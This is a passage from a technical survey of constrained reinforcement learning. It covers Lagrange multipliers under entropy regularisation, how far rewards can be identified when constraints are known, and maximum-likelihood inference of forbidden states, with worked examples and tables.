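An agent with reward r − λc need not behave like the constrained agent. In the two-state world with λ = 0.5, moving to B and staying in A have the same value. The penalised agent is therefore indifferent between the hesitant policy, staying in A forever, and moving at once, even though moving at once incurs a cost of 4 and exceeds the budget.

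The tie is unavoidable because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If the constrained optimum has to randomise, it can therefore be optimal for r − λc only by tying with deterministic policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a simpler example, with two actions that earn rewards of 0 and 1 and a limit of 3/4 on the share of the second. Here λ is 1, so with r − λc as the reward, both actions are worth 0 and every policy is optimal.

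*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a common type of learning algorithm fails to settle on the best policy. The agent must spend at least a third of its time, on long-run average, in each of two regions, and should spend as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each state. The algorithm raises the weight on any region the agent visits less than required, lowers the weight on any region it visits more than required, and trains the agent on the weighted reward. But when one region has the largest weight, the agent maximizes that reward by staying there permanently. The policy therefore keeps switching between regions as the weights change, and stopping the algorithm at any point may leave the agent with a policy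 that stays in one of them.

As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates and to let the policy depend on them. They prove that the agent then meets all of the time requirements in the long run with probability 1, and that its reward is close to the optimum if the adjustments are small.

### When a constrained agent behaves like a penalised one

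The maximum causal entropy model removes the ties. Its policy maximises the expected discounted reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the agent's choices, so the agent gives up some reward to keep its behaviour varied. The added entropy term, a form of regularisation, is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so a blend of two measures for different policies scores higher than the average of their scores. Two such measures can't both be optimal, because their blend would score higher than either.

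Earlier work had expressed doubt that this property always survives the translation from policies to occupancy measures. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that it does, for entropy and for any other strictly convex penalty on the policy. (A strictly convex penalty, once subtracted, makes the objective strictly concave.)

They then proved that the constrained agent's behaviour is exactly that of an unconstrained agent with reward r − λc. The proof has two steps:

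1. If some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, a finite price exists, and the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian at that price. This requirement is called Slater's condition.
2. With strict concavity, the Lagrangian has only one maximiser. The penalised agent must therefore choose the constrained optimum.

Without regularisation, the first step still holds but the second fails. With entropy regularisation, the constrained agent's policy is the exponential (softmax) formula from the first section, with r − λc in place of r. Within a single environment, no amount of data would distinguish an agent with a budget from one whose reward includes a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost. The two agents behave differently when the environment changes, because the λ that enforces the budget changes with it.

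Entropy regularization also makes the Lagrange multiplier λ easier to find. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) shows that, if every policy visits every state often enough, the upper bound from the Lagrangian changes smoothly with λ. Its slope is the unspent part of the budget. With a single budget, an algorithm can therefore find λ by bisection, trying larger values when the agent exceeds the budget and smaller values when it stays under.

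### One choice under a shrinking budget

An example with one state and two actions is enough to compute Lagrange multipliers exactly. The first action has a reward of 0 and no cost, and the second has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. The agent chooses once, so discounting has no effect and the budget b is the largest permitted probability of the second action. The inverse temperature β is 1.

Without a budget, the agent takes the second action with probability e² / (1 + e²), or about 0.88. Any budget below that binds, and the agent then uses all of it. With a penalty of λ, the odds of the second action are exp(2 − λ) to 1. Setting these equal to b / (1 − b) gives the price:

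λ = 2 + log((1 − b) / b)

| Budget | Probability of second action | Price with entropy | Price without entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.88 with entropy, 1 without | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.60 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | no finite price | any price of 2 or more |

With an entropy term, each tenfold cut in a small budget adds about 2.3 to the Lagrange multiplier, so the multiplier grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. Without entropy, each unit of budget adds 2 to the reward, so the multiplier stays at 2 until the budget reaches zero. At a budget of zero, any multiplier of at least 2 makes the first action optimal, and above 2 it is the only optimal choice.

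The difference arises because the entropy agent values variety. Its objective at budget b is 2b plus the entropy −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b), whose slope is infinite at b = 0. Raising the budget from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.076 to the objective, of which 0.056 is entropy. But this is 7.6 per unit of budget, and the rate is even higher for smaller budgets.

A finite penalty therefore never fully stops this agent from taking the second action. With a penalty of 10, it still does so about once in 3,000 choices. If it faced the same choice 1,000 times, it would have about a 28% chance of violating the constraint at least once. A more reliable agent needs a smaller penalty, because the formula divides the logarithm by β. At β = 100 and a budget of 0.01, the required penalty is only 2.05, but no finite penalty is enough for a budget of exactly zero.

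Ying and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shadow price of the budget that explains why the price can diverge. For any policy that stays below the budget, let its slack be the amount left unspent. The price is at most the gap between the best constrained value and that policy's value, divided by the slack. This holds because the policy's value plus the price times its slack cannot exceed the best constrained value. In the example, a policy that never takes the second action has a value of 0 and a slack equal to the full budget b. At a budget of 0.01, the bound is 0.076 / 0.01 = 7.6, compared with the true price of 6.60. At a budget of zero, no policy has any slack, so Slater's condition fails and the bound no longer applies.

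The price for an agent with entropy also grows without limit as the budget falls towards the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, even if that cost isn't zero. Liu and colleagues define a hard constraint in this broader way, as a budget equal to the lowest achievable cost. For the robot on the pier, starting in lane 3, that cost is about 0.087.

Without entropy regularization, the constrained problem is a linear program, so if it has an optimal solution, it also has a finite Lagrange multiplier, even when no policy keeps the expected cost strictly below the budget. Methods that add the accumulated cost to the state, such as Sauté RL, still use an infinite penalty to enforce a limit on every run. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), a large enough finite penalty can enforce a limit on expected cost.

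An agent that refuses a violation no matter how much reward it offers ranks its options first by the risk of a violation and only then by reward. A finite penalty that works in one environment doesn't capture this ranking. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences in an MDP can't be represented by a single number and need a reward with two components in order of priority.

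### Removing forbidden pairs from the model

A hard constraint needs no price if the forbidden pairs are no longer options. Remove them from the model, along with the unavoidable set and any action that might lead into it. The agent then follows the softmax formula over the actions that remain:

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)), summing over permitted actions only.

In the two-action example, only the first action remains, so the agent takes it with probability 1. The entropy term now covers only permitted actions, so its infinite slope at zero probability for the forbidden action no longer matters. If another cost has a positive budget, its Lagrange multiplier is finite as long as some policy in the reduced model keeps that cost strictly below the budget.

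As the penalty in the full model grows, the penalised agent's behaviour approaches that of the agent in the reduced model, if some policy can avoid violations entirely.

### How a ban redistributes probability over trajectories

In the deterministic version of the maximum entropy model, where each trajectory has a weight of exp(β R(τ)), a ban sets the weight of every trajectory that breaks it to zero and leaves the other weights alone:

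P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / Z_F if τ avoids the forbidden set, and 0 otherwise.

Z_F is the sum of the weights of the permitted trajectories. It is smaller than the original Z, so the probability of every permitted trajectory rises by the same factor, Z / Z_F.

For a budget that penalizes each unit of cost by λ, the weight becomes exp(β [R(τ) − λ C(τ)]), where C(τ) is the trajectory's total cost. Each unit of cost multiplies the weight by exp(−βλ), so high-cost trajectories become rarer but remain possible.

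This example adds a third route, worth 8, to the two from the opening example, which are worth 10 and 9. Only the short route has a cost, which is 1, and β is 1.

| Route | No constraint | Budget of 0.09 (price 3) | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, worth 10 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Long, worth 9 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Third, worth 8 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 26.9% |

The long route is about 2.7 times as likely as the third in every column, since neither constraint restricts either route. The ban roughly triples the probability of each. Methods that infer constraints rely on this increase, because banning trajectories the expert never takes makes the ones it does take more probable.

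A ban can also change an agent's choices at places where every action is still allowed. Suppose an agent first turns left or right, the left road then splits into two, and all three routes are worth the same. Each route has a probability of 1/3, so the agent turns left two thirds of the time. If one of the left branches is closed, the two remaining routes have a probability of 1/2 each, and the agent turns left only half the time because it has less reason to choose a road with less variety.

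In a random environment, rescaling the probabilities of whole trajectories gives the wrong result, as it did for the risky shortcut in the first section. Even if the disaster were forbidden, the trajectory in which the shortcut succeeds would keep a probability of about one third. The reduced model removes the shortcut, so the agent always takes the safe path.

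## Inferring the reward when the constraints are known

An observer who knows the dynamics, costs and budgets only has to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out in 2023 what such an observer can and can't learn. Most of their results assume that the observer knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly, so the ambiguity they find would remain even with unlimited data.

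### The min-max problem

Suppose a courier keeps to a speed limit. An unconstrained method compares her with every possible driver, including faster ones who would deliver more, so it can explain her speed only by inferring that she dislikes driving fast. A constrained method compares her only with drivers who also keep to the limit, so it doesn't need to infer that dislike.

To make this precise, let F be the feasible set, and score a behaviour μ under a reward r by

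J(μ, r) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) − f(μ).

Here f is the regularisation term. It is zero for a perfectly rational expert, and −1/β times the entropy of the choices for a maximum causal entropy expert. The expert's shortfall under r is the best score in F minus the expert's own score. Constrained inverse reinforcement learning looks for the rewards that make this shortfall as small as possible:

min over r of max over μ in F of [J(μ, r) − J(μ_E, r)]

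where μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. The shortfall can't be negative, because μ_E itself lies in F. It is zero exactly when the expert is optimal. If at least one candidate reward explains the expert, the solutions are therefore all the candidates that do. If none does, the solutions are the rewards under which the expert falls least short.

Without regularisation, a constant reward is still a solution, for the same reason as in the unconstrained problem. If f is strictly convex, every solution reproduces the expert exactly, as long as the dynamics and budgets stay the same.

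The algorithm that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used updates the policy, the reward weights and the multiplier λ at the same time. The policy takes a step to increase the current reward minus λ times the cost. The weight on each reward feature rises if the expert collects more of that feature than the policy does, and falls if it collects less. λ rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, but never goes below zero. Earlier work had proved that this kind of algorithm converges either when the reward is known or when there are no constraints.

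### Every reward that explains the expert

The central theorem describes the whole set of solutions. A reward explains the expert if and only if it is a sum of four parts:

1. The gradient of f at the expert's behaviour. For a maximum causal entropy expert, this is (1/β) log π(a | s), so actions that the expert chooses often get a higher reward.
2. Any potential shaping term.
3. Any non-negative multiple of each cost whose budget the expert has used up.
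4. Any deduction from the reward of a state-action pair that the expert never visits.

The first part is a reward derived directly from the expert's choices. The other three are changes to the reward that keep the expert's behaviour optimal. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. A bonus proportional to a cost would favour only policies that incur more of that cost, and those would exceed the budget. Lowering the reward of an unused action gives the expert no reason to start using it. The harder half of the theorem is that no other changes keep the expert's behaviour optimal.

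With entropy regularisation and positive budgets, the fourth part disappears because a noisy expert occasionally takes every action. With other kinds of regularisation, it can remain even without constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with a single choice between two actions worth 0 and 2, where f is half the sum of the squared probabilities. The agent always takes the second action, and would do so whenever that action was worth at least 1 more than the first. The result that unlimited data reveals the reward up to shaping therefore depends on the entropy term.

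These results concern rewards that depend on the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the agent's behaviour can reveal only the average reward over the possible next states. With 36 states and 4 actions, such a reward consists of 5,184 numbers, but only 144 averages, one for each pair of state and action, affect what the agent does.

To use the third part, the observer must know which budgets the expert has used up, and noisy data can hide this. The same difficulty arises in inverse optimal control, the control-theory counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) warns that ignoring inequality constraints can cause large errors in the estimated objective. Earlier methods that include these constraints assume the demonstrations reach exactly the same limits an optimal controller would, but human demonstrations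 and noisy measurements often don't. The paper relaxes this assumption with exact penalties, which are finite penalty terms large enough to have the same effect as the limits.

Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, study a controller whose settings must stay between a known minimum and maximum. They prove that the weights of its objective are locally identifiable, and that noise in the data changes the estimate by an amount at most proportional to the size of the noise.

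### The two-action example in reverse

The agent in the earlier example chose once between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 2 and cost 1. With β = 1 and a budget of 0.75, it took the first action with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. Now suppose the observer knows these probabilities, the cost and the budget, but not the rewards.

An observer who ignores the budget takes logarithms and finds a difference in reward of

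log(3/4) − log(1/4) = log 3 ≈ 1.10.

This is the true difference of 2 minus the constraint's penalty of 0.90. Shaping can't change this difference, because with a single state it adds the same constant to both rewards. This observer therefore rules out the true reward.

An observer who takes the budget into account sees that the expert has used all of it. The third part of the theorem then allows any bonus for the second action, so the difference in reward could be 1.10 or any larger value, a range that now includes the true difference.

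Tighter budgets make both kinds of inference worse. The true difference is 2 in every row of this table.

| Budget | Difference found by ignoring the budget | Differences that fit when the budget is known |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 or more |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 or more |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.20 or more |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.60 or more |
| 0 | no finite value | any |

When the budget is 0.1, the observer who ignores the budget wrongly concludes that the expert dislikes its favourite action. The observer who knows the budget doesn't conclude this, but can't tell whether the expert likes the action.

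How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. If the budget falls from 0.75 to 0.5, every difference of 1.10 or more leads to the same prediction, that the agent will take the second action half the time. But without a budget, a difference of 1.10 gives the second action a probability of 75%, the true difference gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%.

An observer learns more from an expert that leaves some of its budget unused. If the true difference were 1, the agent would take the second action 73% of the time even without a budget, so a limit of 75% would have no effect. The third part of the theorem would vanish, and the observer could work out the difference exactly.

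### The reward of a forbidden action

The last row of the table covers a hard constraint. It is easiest to derive for an expert without entropy regularisation, since the theorem then requires only that some policy satisfies the constraints. Suppose that one state-action pair has a positive cost and the budget is zero.

Every policy that obeys the ban has a cost of zero, so the expert uses up its budget of zero. The third part of the theorem therefore lets the observer add any positive multiple of the cost to the reward, which can raise the reward of the forbidden pair by any amount. The expert also never takes the forbidden action, so the fourth part lets the observer lower that reward by any amount. Together, the two parts allow the forbidden pair to have any reward. If the cost covers several forbidden pairs, adding it raises all their rewards at once, but the observer can then use the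 fourth part to lower each one separately, so each can still have any value.

A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. Every permitted policy has zero occupancy on the forbidden pair, so the pair's reward is multiplied by zero in its return. The same argument applies to the rest of the unavoidable set and to any state that the agent could reach only by breaking the rule.

A permitted action that a perfectly rational expert turns down is more informative about the reward than a forbidden one, because it can't be worth more than the action the expert takes instead. An observer who didn't know that an action was forbidden would draw the same conclusion about it, and could be wrong.

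The theorem doesn't apply directly to a maximum entropy expert under a hard constraint. Its proof for entropy regularisation requires a feasible occupancy measure that is positive for every state-action pair, but the occupancy of a banned pair must be zero. The first of the four parts is also infinite for banned actions, because it contains the logarithm of each action's probability, which is zero for those actions. The formula would therefore give no reward that explains the expert, although many rewards do.

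The reduced model from the previous section, which leaves out the forbidden pairs and the unavoidable set, solves the problem because the expert takes every remaining action with positive probability. If no other budget is used up, the observer can recover the rewards of the remaining pairs up to shaping. With a ban on the short route, the agent in the three-route example took the long route 73.1% of the time and the third route 26.9%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1, which is the true difference between their rewards. The short route isn't in the reduced model, so its reward can still be anything.

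### When a reward carries over to new dynamics and budgets

An observer usually wants a reward in order to predict or train behaviour somewhere else. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that inverse reinforcement learning generalises if all the rewards it recovers lead to the same optimal behaviour under the new conditions. They prove that the recovered rewards generalise to all dynamics close to the original, and to every budget, if and only if each equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof relies on assumptions that entropy regularisation satisfies when the budgets leave some room.

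Potential shaping is the main obstacle because the shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged depend on the dynamics. In the two-state world, the original reward was −2 for moving from A to B and 1 for staying in B, while the shaped reward was 6 for moving and −1 for staying. Under both rewards, an agent without entropy regularisation should move to B at once and stay there.

Now suppose that an attempt to leave A succeeds only a quarter of the time, and everything else stays the same. Under the original reward, an agent that keeps trying and then stays in B has an expected return of −2.5, so it should stay in A for a return of 0. Under the shaped reward, each attempt earns 6, and the same plan has an expected return of 12.5. The two rewards now lead to opposite behaviour, although the observer couldn't tell them apart in the original world.

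The proof of the theorem first raises the budgets until none restricts the agent, which removes the ambiguity due to costs. It then shows that, arbitrarily close to the original dynamics, there are two sets of dynamics whose shaping terms have only the constants in common. A reward that works in both can differ from the true reward only by a constant. With more than one state and no restriction on the candidate rewards, this condition never holds, because shaping always allows more than a constant.

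The theorem is about exact agreement, which most applications don't need. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines approximate transfer when the observer has seen experts in two environments. It compares the environments using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first angle is always zero, because constants are shaping terms in every environment. The larger the second angle, the better the recovered reward transfers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this result by having the learner choose the dynamics in which it queries the expert.

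Varying the dynamics doesn't remove the ambiguity caused by a budget. If the experts in both environments use up the same budget, adding a reward bonus proportional to the cost leaves both optimal.

### Restricting the candidate rewards

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume more about the reward. Suppose that it is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the observer can recover the reward exactly if no combination of the features, other than zero, equals a shaping term plus a combination of the costs. In matrix form, the condition is

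rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

where the columns of Φ are the features and the columns of Ξ are the costs and a basis for the shaping terms.

In the three-route example, the rewards are 10, 9 and 8, and the budget puts a penalty of 3 on the short route. The agent therefore takes the routes with probabilities of 9.0%, 66.5% and 24.5%. The routes are 1, 2 and 3 kilometres long, and the observer assumes that the reward depends only on length. Shaping adds the same constant to every route, and the cost applies only to the short route, so any combination of the two gives the other two routes the same value. Length gives them different values, so the rank condition holds.

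The observer can now compare the two routes that have no cost. The long route is e times as likely as the third, so an extra kilometre lowers the reward by 1. The short route's reward must therefore be 1 higher than the long route's. Its low probability makes it look 2 points worse, and the difference of 3 is the penalty from the constraint.

Even if the agent could never take the short route, the observer could estimate that route's reward from its length, but only under the same assumption that nothing else about the route matters to the agent. If the observer added a feature for "takes the short route", the rank condition would fail, because that feature is identical to the cost.

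To check the condition, the observer needs to know the dynamics and the costs, but not the expert's behaviour. The condition can be stricter than necessary, because it guards against adding or subtracting any cost, whereas the theorem allows only additions, and only of costs whose budgets the expert has used up.

### How many demonstrations are enough

A real observer has to estimate the expert's occupancy measure from recorded trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a bound for rewards that are weighted sums of d features, where the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If no feature exceeds R in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned behaviour scores within ε of the expert under the true reward, provided that the observer has

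N = (32R² / ε²) log(2d / δ)

trajectories, rounded up, each of length log(ε / 8R) / log γ, also rounded up.

With R = 1, an error of 0.1, 10 features and 95% confidence, this gives 3,200 × log 400, or about 19,173 demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.99, each must be 437 steps long, so the observer needs about 8.4 million recorded decisions. The score is the discounted average per step, so an error of 0.1 is substantial when the reward lies between −1 and 1.

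The bound follows from limits on two sources of error. Cutting off each trajectory changes the average of a feature by at most ε/8. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average, and here it bounds the sampling error by ε/4 for all the features at once. These errors can affect the choice of both reward and policy, and the total loss is at most ε.

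The number of demonstrations this bound requires depends much more on the desired accuracy than on the number of features. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, about 1.9 million. Going from 10 features to 1,000 raises the requirement only from 19,173 to about 33,900. The formula doesn't include the number of states, the number of constraints or the size of the budgets.

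The guarantee covers behaviour under the original dynamics and budgets, but does not ensure that the learned reward is correct. If the expert is entropy-regularised with β = 1 and the error is 0.1, the guarantee also keeps the learned policy close to the expert's. The absolute differences in action probabilities, summed over the actions in each state, average at most 0.45 over the states the expert visits.

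### A test in a gridworld

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in 2023 in a grid of 36 cells with four possible moves. Each move had a 90% chance of working and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none. The agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas.

They compared constrained inference with inference that ignored the constraints, using two sets of candidate rewards. The smaller set had a feature for each of the 20 cells on the edge of the grid and satisfied the rank condition. The larger set had one for each of the 36 cells and failed the condition because it could represent both the costs and a constant.

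All four learners received the expert's exact occupancy measure. For each learned reward, the table shows how far an agent trained on it scored below the expert, first under the original budgets and then with the budgets removed.

| Inference | Features | Loss with original budgets | Loss with budgets lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constrained | 36 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
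| Unconstrained | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

With 20 features, constrained inference recovered the reward almost perfectly. With 36 features, it matched the expert under the original budgets but made a small error after the budgets were removed, as expected from the theory when the rank condition fails.

The unconstrained learner with 36 features did fairly well under the original budgets. It had enough features to represent a fixed penalty for the restricted areas, but that penalty hurt its performance when the budgets were lifted, and it then had the largest loss of the four learners. With only 20 features, the unconstrained learner couldn't represent the penalty properly and did badly in both tests.

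In a second test, the observer saw between 10 and 10,000 trajectories instead of the exact occupancy measure. As the number of trajectories grew, the policy from constrained inference approached the expert's, while the error of the policy from unconstrained inference remained large. With or without constraints, the learned reward came much closer to the true one when the candidates were limited by the sum of their absolute weights than by the sum of their squared weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to the fact that the first limit tends to produce rewards with few non-zero weights, and the true reward had only two. Both limits also equaled the exact size of the true reward, which an observer wouldn't normally know.

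### Copying the expert without recovering a reward

If the learner will face the same dynamics and budget as the expert, it can skip inferring the reward and copy the expert's behaviour. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this approach with a learner that could observe costs but didn't know the budget, so they used the average cost of the expert's demonstrations as the limit.

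Their methods extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two neural networks against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy receives more reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. A policy that copied the expert perfectly would need no separate limit on cost, but with only ten demonstrations per task the copy is approximate, and its errors can raise the cost.

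Shao and colleagues tested three ways to enforce the limit:

- The Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost and raises λ while the learner is over the limit.
- The meta-gradient method also tunes λ on a part of each batch of data that it keeps for validation.
- The alternating method uses no multiplier. It improves the imitation while the learner is within the limit and reduces the cost otherwise.

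In tests on 12 simulated robot tasks, plain GAIL exceeded the expert's average cost on all 12. The alternating method stayed within that cost on seven tasks, the meta-gradient method on six and the Lagrangian method on five. For three of the tasks, the table shows the learner's reward as a percentage of the expert's and, in brackets, how far its average cost exceeded the expert's.

| Task | Expert's cost | GAIL | Lagrangian | Meta-gradient | Alternating |
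|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 95% (392) | 44% (0) | 81% (0) | 53% (0) |
| Humanoid | 206.6 | 123% (74) | 95% (0) | 96% (3) | 82% (0) |
| CarButton | 196.6 | 61% (18) | 58% (1) | 52% (13) | 42% (0) |

On the Humanoid task, GAIL earned more reward than the expert by incurring a cost that the expert had avoided. Shao and colleagues report that the meta-gradient method balanced reward and cost best overall, but no method was best on every task. On CarButton, the meta-gradient method earned less reward than plain GAIL and still exceeded the expert's cost by 13.

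An earlier method that requires a known budget exceeded the expert's average cost on eight of the 12 tasks, even when its budget was set to 90% of the cost of the expert's cheapest run.

Later methods need less information about costs. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) also matches the expert's occupancy measure, but the learner does not observe the costs. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) infer costs from examples of behaviour to avoid.

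A copied policy doesn't show how the expert would act if the budget changed. In the two-action example, a perfect copy would take the second action 75% of the time and would continue to do so after the budget was lifted, when the expert would switch to 88%. Constrained inference can't predict the 88% either, but it establishes that the expert would take the second action at least 75% of the time without the budget.

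## Inferring forbidden states when the reward is known

In the previous section, the observer knew the constraints and inferred the reward. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), the observer knows the reward and infers the constraints. ICRL starts from a nominal model, which is the environment and known reward without the unknown constraint. If an expert passes up reward that is available in the nominal model, a constraint may be the reason.

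Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the formulation that most later work follows. In their example, a nominal model of driving covers speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The recorded trips never exceed 100 km/h, the road's legal limit, or 4 m/s², the most the car's engine can manage. The method treats the legal and physical limits alike. It can infer a ban on a state, an action, or a feature, meaning any listed property of a state-action pair.

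### How much more likely a constraint makes the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry use the deterministic version of the maximum entropy model, in which a ban sets the weight of every trajectory that breaks it to zero. If N independent demonstrations all respect a candidate constraint C, their likelihood is

P(D | C) = Πᵢ exp(β R(τᵢ)) / (Z_C)ᴺ

where Z_C is the sum of the weights of the trajectories that C permits. If even one demonstration breaks C, the likelihood is zero. The numerator depends only on the demonstrations and the known reward, so the choice between constraints that no demonstration breaks comes down to Z_C.

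Let p be the probability that an agent in the nominal model breaks C. The trajectories that break C then hold a share p of the total weight Z, and removing them leaves Z_C = Z(1 − p), a step that Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, spell out. Adding C therefore multiplies the likelihood by

(Z / Z_C)ᴺ = (1 / (1 − p))ᴺ.

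If all candidates are equally probable beforehand, the most probable one after seeing the demonstrations is the one with the largest p among those that no demonstration violates.

This factor is the inverse of the probability that an agent free to break C would avoid doing so on all N trips. That probability is 1 − p for one trip and (1 − p)ᴺ for N trips in a row. The less likely it is that the expert avoided breaking C by luck, the more the constraint explains.

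| Nominal probability of entering the cell | Chance of missing it on 10 trips | Factor with 10 demonstrations | Factor with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 165 | 1.5 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 35% | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Ten demonstrations that avoid a cell in the middle of the best route are good evidence that the cell is forbidden, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a cell in a remote corner is forbidden.

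If a thousand demonstrations avoid a cell and one crosses it, the likelihood of a ban on that cell is zero under the model, and no further data can raise it. Scobee and Sastry name this as a drawback because someone must first remove every failed run from the data. Methods that allow a positive budget, which the next section covers, can tolerate some violations.

### The preference for the smallest constraint set

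The factor is never below 1, so adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks can't lower the likelihood. If the observer may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the most likely set is every pair that the demonstrations don't contain.

The three-route example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a rule bans the short route and the observer sees ten trips, all along the long route. Banning the short route raises the likelihood by a factor of about 57,000. Banning the third route as well raises it by another factor of 23, although no such rule exists. With only the short route banned, the agent takes the third route 27% of the time, so it has a 4.4% chance of never taking it in ten trips.

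ICRL methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with a map on which bans in the top, middle or bottom row are all consistent with the same detour, but only the ban in the middle row explains the agent's extra steps. Preferring the smallest set is an assumption about which rules are worth inferring, and a real rule may well cover the top and bottom rows too.

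Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to keep the set small:

- The observer can choose from a library of plausible constraints, such as unsafe sets computed from the dynamics.
- The observer can subtract a penalty for each state, action or feature in the set. This means comparing combinations, and 30 candidates already have more than a billion of them.
- The observer can add one constraint at a time and stop early. Scobee and Sastry use this method.

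Stocking and colleagues advise making candidate regions the same size, because more of the nominal trajectories pass through a large region, and it tends to have a higher p wherever the true constraint lies.

### Choosing constraints one at a time

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute how a maximum entropy agent would behave in the current model, which at first is the nominal one.
2. For every candidate that no demonstration breaks, compute p, the share of trajectories that break it at least once.
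3. Add the candidate with the largest p. Also forbid any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left, and repeat until no such action remains.
4. Return to step 1, unless the stopping rule ends the search.

In step 2, p is the probability that the agent enters a cell at least once on a trip, which can be lower than its average number of visits. An agent that crosses a cell five times on one trip in ten, and never on the others, averages 0.5 visits per trip, but p is only 0.1. The standard algorithm for the maximum entropy model computes average visits. Scobee and Sastry modified it to track, for each state, the probability that the agent is there and has already broken the candidate constraint. Only the remaining probability can count as a new violation.

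The second half of step 3 extends each ban to the unavoidable set.

Finding the i constraints that together remove the most probability is a form of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Scobee and Sastry carry over a known guarantee for its greedy solution. After i rounds, the algorithm has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i constraints would remove. This is 75% for two constraints and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%.

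The greedy algorithm can meet its guarantee on the probability removed and still reach a much lower likelihood than the best choice of cells. Suppose that the nominal agent takes the demonstrated route 20% of the time and four other routes 15%, 25%, 25% and 15% of the time. Cell X lies on the first two of these four routes, cell Y on the last two, and cell W on the middle two. The algorithm forbids W first, which removes 50% of the probability, and then X or Y, for a total of 65%. Forbidding X and Y would have removed 80%. The greedy result meets the guarantee, which is at least 60% in this case. But with ten demonstrations, the greedy pair raises the likelihood by a factor of about 36,000, and the best pair raises it by a factor of 9.8 million.

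### When to stop

The likelihood is a poor signal for stopping because it depends on the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For each demonstration, they divide the trajectory's frequency in the data by its probability under the model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the data and the model have the same distribution over trajectories.

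A constraint that no demonstration breaks raises the predicted probability of every demonstrated trajectory by 1/(1 − p), so it lowers the divergence by

log(1 / (1 − p))

where p now refers to the model with all the constraints chosen so far. The algorithm stops when the best remaining candidate lowers the divergence by no more than a threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 for their main results. This is the same as requiring p to be above 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

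The criterion no longer depends on the number of demonstrations. A real constraint that the current model would break on 5% of trips therefore never qualifies, even after 1,000 demonstrations without a violation, which would be very unlikely by chance. With only ten demonstrations, a cell with p just above 9.5% qualifies on very weak evidence, since an agent that was free to enter it would miss it on all ten trips 37% of the time. In the three-route example, the algorithm would wrongly ban the third route.

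### Tests on a grid and with people walking

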